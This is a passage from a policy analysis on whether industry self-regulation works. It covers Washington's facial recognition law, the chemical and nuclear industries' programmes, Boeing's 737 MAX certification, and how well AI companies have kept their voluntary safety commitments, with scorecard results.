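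WaTech's *The good, the bad, and the regulated* (2023), a presentation by the state's technology agency, explains the procedure. An agency that wants a new system must:

1. file a notice of intent with its city council or equivalent body, stating the purpose;
2. draft an accountability report on the decisions the system will support, its rate of false matches, its effects on civil liberties and the handling of data;
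3. take public comments and hold at least three community meetings;
4. publish the final report at least 90 days before using the system, and update it every two years.

The seller must provide a technical connection that allows independent tests of whether accuracy differs across groups. If a test finds a material and unfair difference, the seller has 90 days to implement a plan to reduce it. A trained person with authority to change the outcome must review or oversee decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

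Police need a warrant to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance, live identification or persistent tracking, unless there are exigent circumstances or they have a court order to find a missing person or identify a body. They may not rely on a match alone to establish probable cause, and they must tell a criminal defendant in good time that they used the technology. No agency may use it on people because of their race, immigration status, political views or attendance at a lawful event.

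The act covers nearly everything on Smith's list that concerns government, and some of its provisions are stricter. Smith wanted to require court orders for following a specific person, but the act also restricts live identification. The bill improved during its passage. In January, a handout from the Washington Senate Democrats (2020) described a version that let the head of an agency decide that an emergency justified surveillance.

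But the act covers only state and local agencies and, indirectly, the companies that sell to them. A company can avoid the testing rule by not selling to those agencies, so its incentive to comply is much weaker than the one Smith had in mind when he hoped that one important state could open products to testers everywhere. *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (Pozza and Garriott, 2020) reports that the legislature failed that same March to agree on SB 6281, a general privacy bill that would have affected businesses extensively.

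Smith welcomed the law in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, calling it the first in any state or nation devoted to safeguards on facial recognition. He now described what he had wanted in 2018 as a "legal floor of responsibility". He credited legislators with asking how to use the technology as well as whether to use it, after an earlier debate over a ban had ended in gridlock. The people he thanked included Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a moratorium bill that the ACLU preferred.

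The ACLU of Washington had opposed every version. It objected that nobody has to approve an accountability report and that nothing happens to an agency that breaks the rules. An agency may also use facial recognition in decisions about housing, health care or food if a person reviews them, but people tend to defer to a computer's answer. The governor had vetoed a task force with seats for community representatives. The ACLU also said that agencies could scan whole crowds without restriction. That seems too strong for live scanning, which needs a warrant, but police can run recorded footage through the software later without one.

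### What is known about compliance

The best evidence comes from July 2023, two years after the act took effect. Block (2023), in *Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech*, asked the state's courts office how many surveillance warrants judges had reported, and the answer was none. That could mean police were not tracking people with facial recognition, or that nobody was counting the warrants. Judges have to report a warrant only after they reject it or it expires. King and Spokane counties could not search their records for this type of warrant, and a clerk in Pierce County looked through a batch and found none. A supervising prosecutor in King County was confident he would have known of any, but said such warrants would probably be sealed.

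The reporting duties also do not apply to systems a department already had until it renews the contract. Police in Auburn, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond had experimented with facial recognition since at least 2016, and Block could not find out whether they still used it. In Spokane County, the sheriff's office bought $150,000 worth of video-analysis software whose maker advertises facial recognition. Deputies said they had asked for the feature to be switched off, and county commissioners approved the purchase unanimously with little discussion.

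Some agencies do follow the procedure. In August 2023, WaTech, the state technology agency, filed its *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (2023) early in its planning of a new login system for state services. This one filing is little evidence of whether police departments follow the procedure.

Washington's act gives public agencies duties but sets no penalty for breaching them, so it relies on the agencies' goodwill. A defendant may be able to challenge evidence that police obtained unlawfully, but someone police scanned and never charged would probably not find out about the scan.

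### Pauses, bans and general law

Ten weeks after Inslee signed the act, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the large sellers went further than any law Smith had proposed. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law was in place. MRSC, a non-profit organisation that advises Washington's local governments, also listed Google among the companies refusing to sell to police, and said their aim was to push the federal government to legislate.

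The pauses failed to push Congress to act. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, and Microsoft's condition for ending its own remains unmet. The pauses lasted longer than the race-to-the-bottom argument would suggest, perhaps because police contracts were a small part of these companies' business. But police could still turn to other suppliers, as Smith had warned in July 2018. One was Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs copied from the web.

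Local bans bind the buyer instead, so they apply no matter which company is willing to sell. At least seven US cities had blocked government use by the time Inslee signed SB 6280, and WaTech counted more than 20 city, county or state bans in 2023. Voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved one in 2021. That year, the council of King County, home to Microsoft and Amazon, voted 9 to 0 to stop its sheriff and other county offices from using the technology, or information that others had obtained with it. Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff, country offices* noted that the ordinance lets individuals sue, a means of enforcement the state act lacks. But its reach is small because it does not cover city police forces within the county.

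These two bans are also evidence against the strongest form of the legitimacy objection. Washington's state law did not prevent stricter local rules or eliminate support for them. It may still have made a statewide ban less likely.

The strictest American rule for businesses predates Smith's proposal. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get informed consent before collecting biometric data, and people can sue for up to $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show any actual injury. In 2023 it ruled that every scan was a separate violation, but legislators reversed that rule the next year.

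The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, used its existing powers to regulate facial recognition. In May 2023 it warned that a business might break the ban on unfair practices if it failed to assess foreseeable harms, train its staff or monitor how its system performed. That December it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or ejected innocent customers. A settlement barred the company from using the technology for security or surveillance in its stores for five years. The case covers much of what Smith wanted from testing and human review, but Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020. Investigating one company after the harm is a slow way to set a minimum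 standard for all companies.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from identifying people live and at a distance in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police who rely on an exception normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority, and their country must first have passed a law allowing it. The act also bans the untargeted copying of face images from the web to build recognition databases. Like Smith's proposal, the act provides for court approval, but it also covers the scanning of crowds, which his proposal left out.

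### Smith's warning, eight years on

Smith wrote in 2018 that without action, facial recognition might spread within five years in ways that made social problems worse, and that it would then be much harder to control. Much of his warning came true in shops and other private buildings, including Rite Aid stores. Madison Square Garden's owner used the technology to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing the company. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *About face* described a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who enters, and called the technology "virtually unregulated" in Washington.

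That description slightly understates the legal protections. Washington's older biometric statute exempts security uses and excludes data taken from photographs or video, but its My Health My Data Act of 2023 treats facial data as health data, generally requires consent for collecting it and lets people sue. Still, the state has no general privacy law, although more than 20 others have copied a model first introduced there in 2019 (Kaste, 2026, *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*). This gap is typical of American law on technology and privacy, which relies extensively on self-regulation and sector-specific rules (Fidler and Hurwitz, *An Overview of Facial Recognition Technology Regulation in the United States*).

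Even notice, the simplest item on Smith's list, is required only in some places. New York City has required signs in shops and venues since 2021. Elsewhere in New York State, *Proposed law would require Monroe County businesses to tell customers if they use facial recognition* (Fanelli, 2026) describes a county bill that would also ban the sale of the data and require businesses to destroy it after two years. Congress has not set a national rule for the police either. In September 2026, some members revived a bill to halt federal biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorises it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

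Washington and a few other states therefore put into law the parts of the minimum that restrain government. Large companies refused voluntarily to sell to the police. No national law followed, nor did any general requirement that sellers open their products to independent testers.

Passing Smith's proposals in 2019 would have helped some of the people he was worried about. Testing and human review might have protected many of Rite Aid's customers. But the building in Spokane could still have scanned every visitor if it posted a sign, and a lawyer who walked past a similar sign at Madison Square Garden would have counted as consenting. Smith was right that the technology would spread, but the ACLU had the better case on private surveillance, where it argued that his minimum was too low.

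Smith's claim that delay would make control much harder has held up less well. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reported that Erie County, New York, banned private companies from collecting biometric data after the supermarket chain Wegmans had used facial recognition. The ban is stricter than anything Smith proposed and came almost three years after his deadline.

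## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Some dangerous industries have tried to hold their members to a common standard without waiting for a law, and researchers have studied a few of these attempts closely. Companies in the American chemical industry's programme did no better than companies outside it. The case that the nuclear power industry's programme made its members safer is much stronger. The two programmes checked on their members differently and were backed by very different regulators, so comparing them helps show what a voluntary floor in AI would need.

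### A programme without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of uninvolved chemical companies. Industry polls in the United States showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, who catalogued the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that such codes have emerged in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

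The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme named Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to carry out activities rather than achieve specific results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target and could in principle comply by saving office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade after adopting the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

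In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had worked. They used ten years of the toxic emissions reports that US law has required from factories since 1987, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with the total expected for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

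The firms that joined Responsible Care at the start were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and polluted more for their size and sector. Afterwards, members' scores improved by 0.045 less each year than those of similar non-members, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly changes. King and Lenox then allowed for permanent differences between firms, so the comparison depended on the few that joined or left after 1990. The gap was no longer statistically significant, though it still did not favour the members. The data are therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but fairly good evidence that it did not speed it up.

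The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990. But the speed-up came mainly from companies outside the programme, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members. A simple before-and-after chart would have made the programme look more effective than it was. The same problem arises when AI companies sign a pledge and later report better safety scores, because the scores might have improved anyway.

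Poor performers have reasons to join a programme like this. A company with a bad record is a likely target for campaigners, lawsuits and inspectors, and membership lets it claim that it follows accepted practice. As long as outsiders cannot tell members apart, it gets the same label as the cleanest company. Economists call this adverse selection. If the company then makes less effort because the label has relieved the pressure, they call it moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, also discussed free riding. The whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

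King and Lenox acknowledged that their results could have more innocent explanations. Dirtier companies have more to learn from their peers, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. They also did not measure accidents or worker safety, where the programme might have done better. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, took a more favourable view of Responsible Care, citing research in which executives of leading chemical companies pressed laggards to comply. That pressure may have been real, but the emissions data do not show an effect from it.

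King and Lenox thought part of the trouble was that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch, by contrast, are protecting fish they need. Only well-informed outsiders can tell whether a better reputation reflects less pollution. King and Lenox could check because a law forced large factories to publish their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries.

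### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities went much further after March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO's early years, drawing on well over a hundred interviews. Its title comes from a utility's chief executive, who told his peers that each of them was a hostage of all the others. An accident at one plant could close every plant, because the country had other ways to make electricity.

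INPO inspects each site every two years. According to the oil spill commission, a typical team has about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for a single inspection. They spend two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and analysis. They examine equipment, training and management, and watch operators work through simulator exercises. Because many inspectors run reactors themselves, they know what to look for and can take useful ideas back to their own plants.

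Each site then receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them all the grades. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. One executive told Rees that the meetings amounted to "management by embarrassment". He thought they worked because chief executives are egotistical and none wants to look bad in front of the others. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the passage at length.

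INPO keeps the grades secret from the public. It originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but chief executives worried about the risks of such documents, and the inspectors began to soften their language. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the things that hold members accountable. Confidentiality probably does make inspectors franker, but people who live near a badly run plant cannot find out its grade. They have to rely on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects plants itself and publishes the results. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems it finds at a plant.

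The utilities also have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. According to Captive International (2019), they buy property insurance from a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers almost the entire industry. Under the company's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project, the operator paid a premium of $4,785,000 and could face a later charge of ten times that amount. A costly accident at one plant could therefore lead the insurer to charge the owners of all the others, although it had never done so as of 2019. Ellis also listed insurance rates among the pressures on poorly performing utilities.

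Taylor and Wolak used the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to argue that INPO can enforce its recommendations, but INPO's pressure worked there only after the NRC had shut the plant. INPO had repeatedly told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its managers were not upholding standards, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. While the reactors were idle, an INPO industry panel criticised the company's leaders so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors carried out the reforms.

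The nuclear industry's record has improved greatly since 1979. Taylor and Wolak reported that American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. After Three Mile Island, unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and the country had no further major accident. INPO was only one of several causes. The NRC also changed its oversight, larger operators took over plants from smaller ones, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Because every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare with, which makes the evidence that INPO worked weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

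In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage, which took years to develop. Still, the drop in unplanned shutdowns at the worst plants is roughly what peer pressure should produce.

### What the threat of enforcement adds

INPO's members knew that the NRC was watching them too. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether such scrutiny made companies more likely to keep a promise to police themselves, using records of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions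 or had a poor record of obeying the law.

Short and Toffel explained why inspections helped and explicit threats did not by looking at the companies' motives. A manager who volunteers may believe in the commitment, and regular inspections help keep it from slipping, but a manager who promises in order to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Because regulators choose which facilities to inspect, the data cannot isolate the effect of inspection as well as an experiment could. But the result for poor compliers is consistent with King and Lenox's finding that Responsible Care attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters and did not make its members improve faster than other companies. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

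Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion with penalties in an enforcement pyramid in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts with persuasion at the base, where most cases end. If a company does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

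The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is closure can rarely use it. Closing a company hurts its workers and customers, so its managers may reasonably guess that the regulator will back down. Smaller penalties are easier to impose, which makes each threat more believable and gives the company a reason to settle early. The NRC's *Seabrook Station* (2026), a report on a plant in New Hampshire, describes a typical case at the base. Inspectors found three violations of very low safety significance, and the NRC recorded them without a formal citation. The company can accept this or contest it, knowing that the NRC can also close the plant.

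Ayres and Braithwaite also drew a pyramid of strategies for whole industries. The government starts by letting companies regulate themselves. If that fails, it tries "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules but the government approves and enforces them. It issues detailed commands only after that. New York's RAISE Act, which makes the largest AI developers' own safety plans enforceable, is close to the middle of this pyramid.

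### When the regulator relies on the company

Legal penalties are much less useful if the regulator depends on the company to discover its own violations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify parts of the design on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has managed these employees itself, although they are supposed to represent the FAA.

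Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful but let it act on readings from a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

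In September 2020, the House transportation committee described cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems and had not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses for the job and penalises managers who interfere with them.

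Boeing had strong reasons to avoid these crashes, which cost it about $20 billion in direct expenses and badly hurt its reputation. The rules were also legally binding, but the checks on compliance failed. The oil spill commission had cited aviation's use of private engineers as an example of industry policing itself alongside government. It explained that regulators accept such arrangements because few people have the necessary expertise and government cannot match private salaries, both of which are also true in AI.

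The commission also described a case with even less government checking. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks including Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices.

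An organisation can check its own work well if the people responsible for safety have real power. From 1915 to 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. After 129 people died on the USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, and no submarine certified under it has been lost since. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office audits compliance. If an AI company separated these roles in the same way, the executives who want to launch a model could not overrule the people who judge whether it is safe. But without an outside check, a chief executive could abolish the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

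### How frontier AI compares

These cases suggest five conditions that help self-regulation work. The table compares how far the chemical programme, INPO and the frontier AI companies meet them.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No: about 160 members by 1996, and many firms outside | Yes: 26 utilities by 2015, with none outside | Mostly: six companies signed the 2026 accord |
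| Conduct that others can observe | Partly: the law required emissions reports | Yes: inspections every two years | Partly: outsiders can test released models but see little internal work |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes: one accident could close every plant | Uncertain |
| Power to punish or expel | Weak: the association could expel members but did not | Strong: grades, pressure on boards and insurance costs | Weak: the accord has no legal penalty |
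| Credible legal threat | Partly: pollution laws applied, but did not enforce the codes | Yes: the NRC can shut a plant | Partly: some state laws and occasional federal action |

Leading AI developers' clearest advantage in regulating themselves is their small number. Six chief executives can be embarrassed in front of one another, as the utilities' leaders are. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) covers every US nuclear plant operator, and foreign reactors cannot easily take those operators' customers. By contrast, the six signatories of the White House accord are all American, and foreign developers can offer their models to the same users.

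Competition is also much stronger in AI than in nuclear power. Ellis pointed out that utilities have traditionally served separate regions. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival, and price regulation limited what it could gain by taking risks. Its situation was closer to the trust version of the worked example, in which speed brings little reward, than to a race. Taylor and Wolak worried that even the nuclear industry was changing as more plants sold power in open markets. The owner of a reactor that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run can sometimes sell the power for $3,000 per megawatt-hour, and so is tempted to keep the reactor running when its safety is in doubt. AI companies face a similar temptation whenever a release might put them ahead.

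AI companies would find it difficult to copy the nuclear industry's peer inspections. Ellis noted that nuclear plants use essentially identical technology and have no secrets to protect from one another. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's lab would learn things that Anthropic spends heavily to hide. Independent auditors, whom the accord relies on, could avoid this problem, though they may know less about how the newest systems work. They also lack the nuclear inspectors' long experience with which faults lead to accidents. An unplanned reactor shutdown is easy to count, but researchers still disagree about which test results would show that an AI model is dangerous.

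Whether AI companies share a reputation depends on how the public would react to a disaster. Taylor and Wolak contrasted nuclear power with banking. One nuclear accident threatened every operator because people could do without nuclear power. The backlash after the 2008 financial crisis was much less of a threat to the banking industry's survival because people still needed banks, so banks had less reason to police one another. AI may be becoming more like banking as more businesses come to depend on it. An AI company might even gain from a rival's accident if customers thought its own models were safer.

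AI companies have little power to punish one another, and King and Lenox noted that competition law often restricts the penalties that members of an industry can impose. Some self-regulating bodies, such as FINRA for US brokers, avoid this problem because the law gives them authority. Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* names doctors and lawyers as professions that regulate themselves effectively in many countries, but there too the law usually stops people who lose their licence from practising.

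Mueller and Yoo pointed to a more encouraging example, the private standards that govern the internet, mobile networks and encryption. They argued, fairly, that critics should compare private standards with real regulation, not an ideal version of it. But many internet standards need little enforcement, because a device that doesn't meet them cannot connect to anything. If a developer skips a safety test, its AI model works just as well for users, at least until something goes wrong. The success of standards for connecting devices is therefore weak evidence that voluntary safety standards will be followed.

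The legal threat behind AI companies' promises is real but uneven. In June 2026 the Commerce Department pulled two of Anthropic's models, a step near the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but federal law provides few of the smaller penalties that would normally precede it. The NRC had about 4,000 employees and a $1 billion budget when Taylor and Wolak wrote, and the United States has no AI regulator on that scale. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC has now proposed rewriting its licensing and oversight rules under an executive order to encourage new nuclear power. If its oversight becomes much lighter, the next decade will better test how well INPO works without a strong regulator behind it.

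## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The first joint promises by AI companies listed things for companies to do but provided no inspectors or penalties, which made them more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program than the nuclear operators' institute. The most thorough study of the White House commitments found public evidence that the signatories had done about half of what they promised, though this varied widely between companies.

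### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each company undertook to:

1. have its own staff and outside experts probe its models for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
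2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
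8. apply AI to major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, called the promises "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that they were a valuable first step but wrote in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they had to lead to binding rules. The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody was assigned to check on them. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

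The second large set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at an AI summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House list. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

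Their main duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, was to each publish a safety framework explaining how the company will measure severe risks and what it will do about them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, whereas the White House commitments had no deadline. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. But each company set its own thresholds, much as chemical companies had set their own targets for reducing waste, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

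Some developers had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly recalled this and asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

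### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, they asked whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They counted only information that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

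The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. This is almost the same finding, because the forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored only 37%, so being a large developer with the staff to write safety documents probably mattered more than signing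 early.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, so most of them passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
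| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven documented internal red-teaming, and two covered every risk on the White House list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
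| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper's two figures for model weight security differ because it gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. Weight security has the lowest score whichever figure is used.

Every signatory publicly described what its models can do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. This gap fits Smith's argument about competition, because describing a model's capabilities also advertises it, while safety evaluations cost money and may put customers off.

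These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its model weights well but told nobody would have scored zero. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might have a good reason not to describe its security, since a detailed account could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but observed that at least one company had earned each point for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

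The method can also be too generous. A company earned a point for a documented step even if its other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some indicators are so vague that it is hard to imagine a large company failing them on purpose. The 53% is therefore a reasonable measure of how much an outsider could confirm, but the companies may have done more or less than that.

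The companies described their own compliance more favourably. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say whether it covered its AI systems. To avoid such disputes, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

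### Grades in 2025 and 2026

Two regular scorecards provide more recent evidence, though neither measures compliance with a particular pledge. One is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares the overall grades with those of the previous edition and also shows grades for two of the areas.

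| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

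Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower overall grade in 2026, and only Meta improved. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

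The index seems to have made companies more open. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies answered the survey for the first time for the winter edition. But the grades depend on what seven reviewers think a responsible company should do, which is often more than the companies promised. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades also don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

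The other scorecard rates companies out of 100 on how open they are about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index rather than to companies' conduct, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The added companies cannot explain that drop, but the new criteria might explain some of it.

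Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four in this group about five times as many points on average as the other nine for openness about the resources that go into a model. Business customers may be asking for the information, which would support Smith's hope that informed buyers can reward better conduct. Otherwise, as Stanford HAI observed, openness depends mostly on how much each company cares about it rather than on industry-wide incentives. If a voluntary floor were working, companies would differ much less in how open they are.

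### Late and missing safety reports

Several well-known models came out without the safety reports people expected. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

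In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models, because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. The White House commitments give this reasoning some support, since they covered only models that advanced the frontier. But OpenAI itself decided whether the duty applied.

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit. It then missed its own deadline for the final version, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The report and the final framework both appeared that August.

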